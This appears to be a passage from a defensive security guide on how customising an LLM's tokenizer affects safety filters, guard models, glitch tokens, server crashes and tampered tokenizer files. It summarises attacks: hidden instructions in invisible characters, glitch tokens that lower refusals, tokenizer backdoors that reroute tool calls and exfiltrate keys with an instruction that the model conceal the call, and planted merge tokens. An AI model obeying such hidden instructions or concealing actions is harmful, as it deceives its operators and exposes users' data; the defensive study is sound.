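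### Blocklists of token IDs

Some filters look for particular token IDs, which is fast and needs no second model. Suppose the hospital sends any summary containing "stop insulin" to a pharmacist, using a rule that looks for the IDs of those two words in sequence. The team then adds "insulin glargine", a long-acting form of the drug, as a domain token. The table shows the effect on the phrase "stop insulin glargine", with invented IDs and spaces left out.

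| Vocabulary | Tokens | IDs | Rule finds 4410, 7302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | stop · insulin · gl · arg · ine | 4410, 7302, 905, 1189, 483 | yes |
| After | stop · insulin glargine | 4410, 32002 | no |

The rule stops working without raising an error. Rebuilding the blocklist doesn't help, because "stop insulin" on its own still encodes as 4410 and 7302. A search of the decoded text would find the phrase in both cases, unless the team registered the new token as special and the decoder drops it.

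ID rules have another weakness when they check a model's output, because different lists of IDs can decode to the same string. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) gives the example of "tokenization", which Llama 3 encodes as two tokens but which can also be spelled with three. The toy vocabulary from the first section allows four spellings of "dose": *dose*, *dos* + *e*, *d* + *os* + *e*, and *d* + *o* + *s* + *e*. When someone can send only text, the tokenizer determines the spelling, but a model writes one token at a time and can produce any of the four. A rule that forbids only the ID for *dose* therefore leaves the model three ways to write the word.

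Spaces cause similar trouble. In vLLM's source code, the *logits process* that stops a model from writing banned words encodes each word with and without a leading space, because the two forms may have different IDs. It keeps the form with the space only if its first ID differs and both forms have the same number of tokens. Judging by that code, if a word takes two tokens at the start of a text but one after a space, only the two-token form is banned, and the model could still write the word in the middle of a sentence. *Safety Instincts* (2025) searched the output of several model families for refusal phrases, matching each phrase with and without surrounding spaces and ignoring case.

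A list made for one model also transfers badly to another. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) presents a method that uses a short list of tokens linked to safe behaviour to preserve a model's safety training during fine-tuning. The researchers had to identify these tokens again for each model. Only four of the top ten tokens for Gemma-2-9B were also in the top ten for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's list included "cannot", while Llama's had "can" and "'t", partly because the two models word refusals differently.

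A team can run into this without customising anything. Willison (2026) noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to be the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer, so a routine upgrade from version 4.6 could alter the effect of any limit or threshold set in tokens.

### Monitors that follow the output token by token

Streaming guards check a reply while the model is still writing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that immediately sends each output token to a guard, which labels it safe, unsafe or controversial. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of Arabic language models, describes this guard as a classifier built on Qwen3 that considers all the tokens so far.

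That arrangement is convenient if the main model is also a Qwen3 model with the same vocabulary. If the team adds a domain token only to the main model, the guard has no learned embedding for the new ID. The software can avoid this by converting the output to text and encoding it again with the guard's tokenizer, but one output token may then become several guard tokens, so the guard's scores would no longer line up with the main model's tokens.

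Token boundaries also limit when a monitor can act. *ADTGuard* (2026), which scores each Qwen3 token, describes a 236-token reply that offered personalised taunts as light-hearted suggestions. The risk score first passed 0.5 at token 105, a piece of Markdown formatting, and the monitor withheld everything from that token on. By then the user had received four of the suggestions. If a domain token contained a whole phrase, such a monitor would have one chance to intervene instead of several. The monitor should therefore score each token before the software releases it, as ADTGuard does.

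A guard's training labels can also depend on one tokenizer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) attaches its labels to token positions when the tokenizer stays the same. To use the labels with models that have other tokenizers, the researchers decoded each partial reply into text and attached the label to that text. A team could do the same with its own test data before changing a vocabulary, so that the labels remain usable afterwards.

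### Instructions in invisible characters

A person checking a text cannot see zero-width and other invisible characters, but a tokenizer may still pass them to the model. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models would follow instructions hidden this way. It used 30 trivia questions, each with a correct visible answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. Each question had nine versions, one without hidden text as a control and eight that combined two encodings with four levels of hints, making 270 cases. One encoding used two zero-width characters as a binary code, and the other used Unicode's tag characters, which are invisible counterparts of ordinary letters.

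Graves ran every model with and without a tool for executing Python code, which produced 8,308 outputs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave only the hidden answer. The last two columns combine the runs with and without the tool.

| Model | No tool | Tool | Zero-width code | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 | 18.2 | 43.3 |
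| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 0.1 |

The tool made the largest difference, because a model could write a short program to decode the hidden text. The hints mattered almost as much. Without either, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1 percent of the time, and with a tool but no hints the rate was at most 11 percent. An outsider who can only send a letter cannot add a hint to the system prompt, so the higher figures mostly measure whether the models can decode the text. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

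The two OpenAI models followed the zero-width code more often than the tag characters, while Claude Opus and Sonnet did the opposite. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers may represent these characters differently, but he did not inspect the tokenizers. This is probably not the full explanation, because Haiku slightly favoured the zero-width code, and the three Claude models in the table shared a tokenizer if Willison is right that Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with a new one. Training probably accounts for some of the difference.

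A guard from one company may be unable to decode hidden text that another company's model can decode. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, found that variation selectors, another class of invisible characters, can also carry attacks. In the six tokenizers they examined, each selector usually takes three or four tokens.

Graves considers filtering in the tokenizer the most robust defence, because the model then never receives the hidden text. But deleting every zero-width character would damage legitimate text, since Indic scripts and some emoji need them, so he recommends targeting the patterns that the encodings use. In the zero-width code, each hidden letter takes eight invisible characters in a row, so a limit on the length of such runs would catch the code and leave a Hindi name intact. As with other deletion rules, the guard has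 to check the text after the deletion.

### Checking the raw and the normalised text

The hospital's dual check stops a letter if either the original or a normalised copy fails. The same principle applies to any transformation. In *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of 41 risk patterns in language model systems, Schwarz (2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until it has been classified again. Schwarz presents this as a design principle and did not test it as a defence.

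The second check can't reduce false alarms and may add some. If each check wrongly flags one percent of harmless letters, the two together flag between one and two percent, depending on how often they flag the same ones. The team can reduce the extra work by skipping the second check when both copies are identical, as they are for most plain English letters. The copies differ most often when the text is full of formulas. A rule that looks for implausibly high values might pass "7.2 × 10⁹" in the original but reject "7.2 × 109" in the copy, or miss an error because the copy contains a more ordinary number.

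A guard's own normaliser can also defeat the purpose of the dual check. Prompt Guard 2 applies NFKC to all its input, so it never processes the raw letter. It would lose exponents even if the hospital had removed NFKC from its main tokenizer to protect them. A plain text search for markers avoids this because it can examine the original characters.

Dual checks do nothing against Chester's rewordings. Those consist of ordinary letters and spaces, so the raw and normalised copies are the same.

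### Parity tests

A parity test runs the same texts through the guard and the production tokenizer to find differences that an attacker could use. The two will rarely produce the same token IDs, so comparing IDs directly is pointless. A more useful requirement concerns pairs of texts that the main model cannot tell apart. If *m(t)* is the list of IDs that the main model receives for a text *t*, and *g(t)* is the guard's verdict, then for any two texts *t* and *t′*:

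if *m(t)* = *m(t′)*, then *g(t)* = *g(t′)*

The hospital's first setup fails this test because its filter blocked only one of two spellings that gave the model the same ID. Any pair that fails shows that someone can change the guard's verdict without changing what the model receives. It is harmless for a guard to give the same verdict on two texts that the model treats differently.

Passing this test is not enough, because rewording a request to confuse the guard also changes the main model's token IDs. To find such cases, a team needs to run the guard on harmful texts and on altered versions that the main model still understands, then compare how many of each it misses. NHIMG, an industry site, recommends validating the model, the classifier and the sanitiser on the same samples with the same tokenizer. Using the same samples is sound advice, but each component should be tested with the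 tokenizer it has in production. A guard cannot simply adopt the main model's tokenizer, because the IDs would point to the wrong embeddings.

The samples should include harmless domain text so that the test also measures false alarms. Drug codes and chemical formulas may break into pieces that were rare in the guard's training data. Rare scripts need their own samples, too. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Arabic or Chinese, so a clinic that handles many letters written in Arabic could not rely on the published results. The section on testing a tokenizer change covers how to run these tests during a review.

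### Counting characters per token

A tokenizer can help detect text disguised with a cipher. Its vocabulary comes from ordinary language, so it splits ordinary text into fairly long tokens and enciphered text into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens and flagging text below a threshold. In its example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 tokens after a simple letter-substitution cipher (2.1 characters per token).

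Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways, including Base64 (a common way of writing data as letters and digits) and reversed text. The table gives the best threshold for each of four tokenizers and the accuracy over all the prompts. They don't state a false alarm rate, so the last column is an estimate. On each tokenizer, accuracy was identical for four of the five disguises, which suggests that the errors came from the natural prompts that all four comparisons shared. If so, an overall error rate of 0.6 percent would mean that 1.2 percent of natural prompts raised a false alarm, because half the texts in each comparison were natural.

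| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, percent | Estimated false alarms, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7 | 1.2 |

These results are probably optimistic, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent can be inconvenient when attacks are rare. If one letter in 10,000 were disguised, the hospital would have to check 40 to 120 false alarms to find it.

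Clinical text would probably do worse. The sentence "give 5 mg/kg at noon" has 20 characters. The first section's tokenizer split it into six tokens, or 3.3 characters each, because "mg/kg" was an added token. If that unit took three tokens, the sentence would take eight, or 2.5 characters each, which is below every threshold in the table. Laboratory codes and chemical formulas are likely to cause the same problem, and the paper doesn't test them separately. A team therefore has to set the threshold again after every vocabulary change. Adding domain tokens raises the average for legitimate letters, but many long domain tokens in a letter could also hide a short disguised passage. To find such passages, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest applying the threshold to a sliding window of about five tokens, but in a clinical letter that window would often contain only a dose.

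The method separates disguised text from other scripts much less well, because undisguised Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which often splits such characters across several tokens. Decoding each token separately then produces more characters than the original text had, which identifies the script. This step prevents false alarms on Chinese or Arabic but does not detect disguised text in those languages, and the study did not test such text. An English letter with one Arabic name would score slightly above the value for plain English, so the team would have to choose a threshold.

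Characters per token is therefore more useful for flagging a letter for a closer check than for rejecting it. It may also help detect invisible characters, which can take several tokens each, but the paper does not test them.

### The same input before and after a vocabulary change

No published study appears to have compared a guard model's classifications of the same inputs before and after a vocabulary change. The upgrade from Prompt Guard 1 to Prompt Guard 2 comes close to such a comparison, but Meta changed the tokenizer, the training data and the training objective together. At a threshold that falsely flagged one percent of harmless English prompts, the share of attacks caught rose from 21.2 to 97.5 percent, an increase Meta attributes to the new objective.

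*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines a related problem, how model updates affect safety classifiers that take another model's embeddings as input. It found that very small updates can break toxicity detection without any visible sign. The researchers recommend retraining the classifier after every update and warn against relying on its confidence scores to detect a failure. A team that adds tokens usually fine-tunes the model as well, which changes its embeddings, so such a classifier also needs retraining after a vocabulary change.

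If a guard has its own tokenizer and weights, editing only the main tokenizer cannot change its verdict on a given text. The edit can still change how the main model responds to texts that the guard lets through, so a before-and-after test of such a guard has to include the main model. For ID blocklists and streaming guards that take the main model's tokens directly, the edit can change the verdict, and a team can measure this by running the same texts through both versions of the filter.

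## New tokens the model has not learned

Adding a token to the main tokenizer also changes the main model, because each new token needs its own row in the embedding table, and that row is untrained.

### What a new row contains

Most models have a second table, the same shape as the embedding table, at the output end. The model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with that token's row. Some models use one table for both purposes. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) notes that a new token needs a row at both ends.

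The software has to fill the new rows with something. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, describe the default in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which draws each new row at random from a narrow range around the average of the existing rows:

new row ~ N(μ, αΣ)

Here μ is the average row, Σ describes how much the existing rows vary, and α is a small number such as 0.00001. The difference between two new rows is therefore only about 0.3 percent (the square root of α) of the difference between two ordinary rows. If the hospital adds both "mg/kg" and "mcg/kg", the model at first can hardly tell a dose in milligrams from one in micrograms, though the units differ by a factor of a thousand. It could tell them apart before, because the tokenizer split each unit into familiar pieces.

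Other starting values also have drawbacks. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) uses the plain average, so all new tokens have the same row until further training separates them. It warns that random numbers can destabilise training and that rows of zeros have the wrong magnitude. Copying rows from another model carries a security risk. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* describes a planted token that does nothing in its original model but becomes active in the model that receives it.

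A better starting row for a new token is the average of the rows for the pieces that the old tokenizer would have produced. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used this rule to expand a vocabulary of about 65,000 entries to 125,017. Of these, 63,151 copied the row of a single old token, and the other 61,866 started as averages of two or more. The paper claims only that the average is a sensible starting point. It ignores order, so "mg/ml" and "ml/mg" would start with identical rows if the old tokenizer split both into the same three pieces.

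The starting value also affects what the model writes. If a new token's output row is the average of several others, its score is the average of theirs. Suppose the model is about to name a drug and scores the pieces *insulin*, *gl*, *arg* and *ine* at 12, 3, −2 and 1. The new token "insulin glargine" then scores 3.5, making it about 4,900 times less likely than *insulin*. Until someone trains the new token, the model will keep writing the drug's name in pieces, and an output rule that checks only for the new ID won't catch it.

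Training eventually corrects a poor start, but this takes more training steps. Joshi and colleagues added 25,600 Hindi tokens to an Nvidia model and compared more than 20 ways of filling the rows. The best, a variant of averaging the pieces, reached a similar loss (a measure of prediction error) in less than a sixth of the steps that the library's default needed. After 500 steps it had passed the accuracy that the default reached after 3,500. By their figures, 500 steps is about 4.2 billion tokens of text, or 8.4 million hospital letters of 500 tokens each. A hospital with a few dozen new terms needs far less text, but it also has far less text in which those terms appear.

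### Tokens that training missed

Publishers' own models also contain tokens that received little training. Land and Bartolo (2024) call these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They arise because developers usually build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. For example, a user name repeated thousands of times on one website can get its own token but hardly appear in the training data. When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may invent content or produce garbled text, so people also call them glitch tokens.

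Land and Bartolo found these tokens by examining the model's weights. At each training step, the model lowers the scores of the tokens that were not the correct next token. A token that is never correct is always pushed down, so the output rows of all such tokens drift in a similar direction. The researchers averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, and called the result *u*. They then measured how far each row *e* points away from it:

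distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

A value near zero suggests that training missed the token. Where the input table is separate, a simpler sign is a row whose weights are close to zero. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, so a row that no text uses shrinks towards zero.

Neither sign proves that a token causes trouble, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it less than a 1 percent chance of coming next in every prompt. On the open model OLMo v1.7, testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 most suspicious. Across the models they studied, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

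Models that share a tokenizer show how much the training text matters.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset to build the tokenizer and train the model, but OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with different training data. Customising a vocabulary creates the same mismatch between tokenizer and training data on a smaller scale. Land and Bartolo found that configuration errors were particularly common where tokens had been manually added to an existing tokenizer. For example, Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produced and that were never trained.

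These signs work less well on tokens that a customer has just added. The new rows start near the average of the others or as a mixture of old ones, so their size may not be close to zero. Where the input table is separate, a more direct check is to save the new rows before fine-tuning and measure how far each has moved afterwards. If a row has barely moved, the model has learned almost nothing about that token.

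Later research looks beyond the size and direction of single rows. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the rows of glitch tokens cluster together, and used the clusters to speed up the search. In three real datasets with more than 700 million tokens in total, over 2 percent of the tokens were glitch tokens, so ordinary users meet them too. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction unusually uncertain. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) proposes a mathematical analysis of the output table, which does not require running the model, as a complement to the other methods.

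The most recent count, in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), is much higher. It covers every vocabulary entry of ten models and labels an average of 14.88 percent as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, whereas Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same vocabulary size. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. Tang and colleagues asked the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labelled it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. A model receives an ID instead of letters, so it can use a word correctly and still miscount its characters. For a security review, Land and Bartolo's narrower count is the better guide to tokens that training missed.

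The wider count still includes tokens that cause real errors. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", an icon library whose name is a glitch token. When asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space after "fort", the model described the library correctly.

### Refusals after a vocabulary change

There seems to be no published study of whether extending a vocabulary changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. The nearest evidence comes from glitch tokens in existing vocabularies. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, then repeated the test with the glitch tokens' IDs replaced by other IDs that decode to the same text. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced unsafe output. Another model judged the outputs, and it agreed with human reviewers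 on 93 percent of a sample.

| Model | Glitch tokens left in place | Same text, other IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 4.1 |

Since the text was the same in both runs, the difference comes from the token IDs. Tang and colleagues did not report results for the same requests without glitch tokens, so the table does not show how much the glitch tokens weakened the models' usual refusals. They also did not test tokens added by a customer. Like a glitch token, a new row near the average of the others has had no useful training, but it may behave differently.

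A vocabulary change could also affect refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that refusals depend heavily on individual words. Adding one unrelated but harmful-sounding word to a request raised refusal rates by up to 49 percentage points, and replacing one ordinary word in a harmless prompt with a synonym lowered them by up to 28. If the hospital makes the name of an opioid into a single token, the model may lose any caution it had learned to attach to the old pieces. Setting the new token's initial embedding to the average of the old pieces' embeddings might keep some of that caution.

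The fine-tuning that new tokens need can also weaken refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that a stock refusal, such as a fixed apology followed by a statement that the model cannot help, is easy to teach and easy for later fine-tuning to overwrite. A model could therefore refuse less often even if the new tokens themselves were harmless. To tell whether the tokens or the fine-tuning caused the drop, a team would have to fine-tune another copy of the model on the same text with the old vocabulary and compare refusal rates.

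### When an ID has no row

IDs start at 0, so a table with *R* rows covers IDs 0 to *R* − 1. Suppose the hospital's model began with 32,000 tokens and the team added "mg/kg", `@@order` and "insulin glargine". The table compares this case with two published models.

| Case | Vocabulary entries | Rows in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, table not resized | 32,003 | 32,000 | IDs 32000 to 32002 have no row |
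| Hospital, table resized | 32,003 | 32,003 | Three untrained rows |
| Nvidia model with Hindi tokens | 131,072 + 25,600 = 156,672 | At least 156,672 | 25,600 new rows to train |
| GPT-J with GPT-2's tokenizer | 50,257 | 50,400 | 143 spare rows |

In the first case, the model fails as soon as a letter mentions a dose in mg/kg. On an ordinary processor, the program usually stops with an error that gives the bad index. On a graphics processor (GPU), the failed lookup can crash the whole process, so other users' requests fail too.

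OSV's *CVE-2026-54234*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a crash of this kind in vLLM during speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. A sequence of otherwise valid requests could make vLLM produce an ID equal to the vocabulary size, one past the last valid ID. vLLM converted this ID to −1 and passed it to the drafting model, and the lookup crashed the engine. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, the outage affects all clients until someone restarts the worker process. The vLLM project fixed the flaw in version 0.24.0. Checking the users' text would not have caught the bad ID, because it arose inside the server.

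Spare rows cause a problem that is easier to miss. If a team adds 100 tokens to GPT-J, the tokens get IDs 50257 to 50356, which all have rows already. No error occurs, so the team gets no reminder to give those rows sensible starting values. Resizing the table to match the new vocabulary would shrink it from 50,400 rows to 50,357.

### Special tokens that stop the server

A token can also crash a server even when it has an embedding row and the model has learned it, because the surrounding software acts on some token IDs directly. Models that accept images or video use placeholder tokens to mark where the image or video data belongs, and the server replaces each placeholder with that data. In *Token Injection*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed that a user can crash the server by typing a placeholder as text without attaching a picture.

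The vLLM server counted the video placeholders in the prompt and looked up each video's dimensions. The list of dimensions was empty, so the lookup failed and a single request crashed the engine. In TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, one request corrupted the server's internal state and the next crashed the GPU worker. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, crashed when it tried to read memory outside the permitted range. Ding and colleagues also reported problems in other serving programs and in cloud services. The table gives the vendors' responses as of the talk.

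| Vendor or project | Response |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama, Hugging Face's TGI | None |
| MLX | Not a vulnerability |
| Google, Nvidia, Microsoft | Fixed |
| Meta | Users can disrupt only their own service |

The entry for vLLM needs a correction. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), published about five months after the talk, lists every version from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0 as affected. The earlier fix may have been partial or still unreleased. An operator who relied on the slides and kept an older version would have stayed exposed. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) rates it high. According to GCVE's *GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f*, some installations return an error for the request, while others lose a worker until someone restarts it by hand.

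Crashes were the worst result Ding and colleagues demonstrated. They also built a tool that sent many varied inputs to look for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and found none. They call for deeper research because they tested from outside without examining the code. The memory error in Ollama supports that call, since errors of that type sometimes let an attacker do more than stop a program.

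Placeholders can also slow a server down without crashing it. Debian's *CVE-2025-46560* describes a flaw in vLLM versions 0.8.0 up to 0.8.5. These versions replaced each audio or image placeholder with a run of repeated tokens, but joined lists inefficiently, so the work grew with the square of the input length. One crafted request could therefore exhaust the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* recommends working out all the positions and lengths before replacing any placeholders.

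A customised tokenizer can recreate the fault that crashed vLLM. If the hospital adds a token that its software replaces with a scanned page, anyone who types that token in a letter without attaching a scan produces the same mismatch. The fault is then in the hospital's own code, which no outside advisory will cover.

### Training the tokens and closing the gaps

Every new token needs training text that contains it. Before training, the team can encode its training set with the new tokenizer and count how often each added token appears. There is no clear threshold for how many appearances are enough. On OLMo, Land and Bartolo's indicators of under-training changed steadily with a token's frequency, from tokens that never appeared in training to the most common ones. A token that appears only a few times is best left out, since the model has already learned the smaller tokens that make it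 up.

*Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) initialised the embedding of each new e-commerce token as the average of the embeddings of its pieces, then trained the whole model on text from the same field. The alternative is to train only the new rows and freeze everything else. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites two earlier systems in which this worked, one for calling tools and one for recognising objects in images. Freezing is safer because, on a prompt without new tokens, the model's computation changes only in that the new tokens receive some probability as the next token. The model should therefore still refuse most of what it refused before. Prompts that contain new tokens still need testing.

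If a token already in use turns out to be under-trained, deleting the rule that builds it is a poor repair. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the rule for the fragment "rastructure" also broke the ordinary word "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer built from it. The share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 11.86 to 12.74 percent. Their method leaves the tokenizer unchanged and, after encoding, replaces the glitch token's ID with a tested sequence of other IDs for the same text. It repaired 85.1 percent of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. Any change to the vocabulary or the weights requires rebuilding the list of replacements, which took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

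To prevent lookup failures, the server should reject any ID below 0 or above the highest one in the vocabulary before the ID reaches the GPU. The vocabulary is a better limit than the table because a check against the table can accept spare IDs that no text should produce, such as the 143 on GPT-J. The check also has to cover IDs that the server generates itself, as the speculative decoding flaw showed.

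Publishers often include unused reserved tokens so that customers can fine-tune a model without changing its tokenizer or resizing its embedding table. AI21's Jamba had 1,542 untrained special tokens when Land and Bartolo examined it. Anyone whose text the model reads can type the spelling of such a token. If the encoder cannot produce added tokens from message text, senders cannot reach the unused ones or insert placeholders by typing them. The `split_special_tokens` option would also block unused tokens that carry the special flag, but Ding and colleagues say that almost no open model turns it on and that serving software fails to start when it is on.

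This protection can fail in two ways. Land and Bartolo found that some supposedly blank reserved tokens had appeared in training, probably because web pages and code mentioned them and the tokenizer converted the text. A team should therefore check a reserved token's row before giving it a new meaning. Land and Bartolo also found that StarCoder2's tokenizer lacked an entry for one byte and used the end-of-text marker instead. Text containing that byte could produce a control token without spelling it out, so a reviewer has to find out which ID a tokenizer uses for input it cannot encode.

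Software that replaces placeholders with pictures or scans should reject any request in which the number of placeholders differs from the number of attachments. Teams that run vLLM need version 0.24.0 or later to get the fixes for all three flaws.

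## Tampered tokenizer files and how to detect them

An attacker who can edit a tokenizer's files can change which words of the hospital's own prompt reach the model, or alter the model's reply after it is generated, without typing anything into a letter.

### Why a text file is as sensitive as the weights

The weights fix what each ID means to the model, and the vocabulary file fixes which string has which ID. If *E* stands for encoding, *f* for the model's computation and *D* for decoding, the reply to a text *t* is

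reply = *D*(*f*(*E*(*t*)))

A model is trained with a specific mapping between strings and token IDs. Anyone who changes that mapping can change the model's replies without changing any of its weights.

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* argues that attackers might prefer the tokenizer file to the weights because people can read and edit it, and because publishers often reuse one tokenizer across hundreds of derived models without changing it when they retrain. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* proposed planting hidden behaviour in a model without retraining it, by swapping in a tokenizer that mishandles a few chosen words and treats all others normally.

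### Remapping a word on the way in or on the way out

In NVIDIA's example, the vocabulary of a BERT model gives "deny" the ID 9772 and "allow" the ID 3499. An attacker changes the ID of "deny" to 3499, so the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". The software loads the edited file without an error because common tokenizer code does not require each string to have its own ID.

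NVIDIA calls this an encoding attack and distinguishes it from a decoding attack, in which the model receives the right IDs and produces the right answer, but the tampered file converts the answer's ID into the wrong word. For example, the model outputs the ID for "deny", but the program that acts on the reply receives "allow".

The edit to "deny" leaves a trace because two strings now share ID 3499 and no string has 9772. Decoding 3499 could produce either word, so the change might show up in a log. A more careful attacker could swap the two IDs. The table shows the effect of each edit on the sentence (101 and 102 mark its start and end).

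| Vocabulary | IDs the model receives | The same IDs decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 | deny all unauthorized users |
| "deny" given the ID of "allow" | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 | "deny" or "allow", depending on the software |
| The two IDs swapped | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 | deny all unauthorized users |

Swapping two token IDs changes both encoding and decoding, so the errors cancel when the model only copies a word. If someone swaps the IDs of "mg/kg" and "mcg/kg" after the hospital has fine-tuned its model on both, summaries still show the right unit, because the wrong ID goes in and the same wrong ID comes out. The harm appears when the model relies on what it learned in training. If a letter mistakenly orders fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 1 mg/kg, the model receives the ID it learned as "mcg/kg". A dose of 1 mcg/kg is ordinary,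 so the model has no basis for flagging the error. The letter and summary in the log still agree, so a tester who checks only whether summaries copy doses correctly would pass this tokenizer.

According to NVIDIA, an attacker without access to the publisher's repository could still edit the tokenizer file in the cache (the local folder where the software keeps downloads), alter it while a team builds its server software, or plant a script that edits it whenever someone opens a programming notebook. These changes happen after the download, so a check made only at download misses them.

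### What HiddenLayer changed in a model's output

The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated the decoding attack on an agent in May 2026. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, replaced single strings in the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, without changing their IDs. The model still chose the same tokens, but the decoder converted them to different text.

He altered three kinds of output. He rerouted web addresses in the model's replies and tool calls through a server the attacker controlled, which passed each request on so that everything seemed to work. He changed a harmless command that lists files into one that deletes a file of secrets. He also added an unrequested tool call to every legitimate one. In the demonstration, this extra call sent the system's passwords and access keys to the attacker, whose server sent back an instruction that the model never mention the call.

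*Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026), a blog post from the consultancy ControlPlane, explains why the attack is reliable. The attacker alters punctuation or syntax that occurs in every web address or tool call, so they do not have to guess what the model will write, and the altered address or call is still valid. Existing scanners look for malicious weights, embedded programs and code that runs when a model loads, and an altered vocabulary contains none of these.

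The attack works on models stored as SafeTensors or ONNX, two formats that rely on a separate tokenizer.json, and on GGUF files. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so an altered entry passes into every model derived from the tampered one. Culafi (2026) reports in the Dark Reading article *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak* that only models run locally are vulnerable, because the attack depends on changing local files. Hugging Face's Inference API, which runs models on hosted servers, was not affected. Customers of a hosted service still rely on the provider's copy being intact and usually cannot inspect it. The hospital runs its own copy of an open model, so it is exposed.

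Filters on token IDs cannot detect this attack because the model outputs the correct IDs, but a check on the decoded text immediately before a tool runs can. For example, if the hospital's agent may contact only three listed web addresses, the check blocks a request rerouted to any other address. Holmes also recommends limiting which tools and secrets an agent can access, which reduces the damage from an undetected change.

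### Tokens planted for a merge

A team can also import sabotage when it takes vocabulary from another model. The planted tokens mentioned in the previous section do nothing in the source model but become active in the model that imports them. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism and calls these entries breaker tokens.

Developers who combine two models often move tokens from a donor model into a base model that lacks them. The base has no rows for these tokens, so a merging tool estimates them. It looks for weights β that rebuild the token's donor row from the rows of tokens that both models share, then applies the same weights to the base's rows:

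donor row ≈ Σ β*ᵢ* × (donor row of shared token *i*)

new base row = Σ β*ᵢ* × (base row of shared token *i*)

The same weighted sum of shared tokens' rows can be almost zero in the donor and large in the base. Suppose two shared tokens have the rows (3, 1) and (3, 1.1) in the donor, but (3, 1) and (−2, 2) in the base. Weights of 1 and −1 produce (0, −0.1) in the donor and (5, −1) in the base. The real attack uses many more shared tokens and aims the base row in the average direction of the model's internal state, so that the model gives the token a high score after almost any text.

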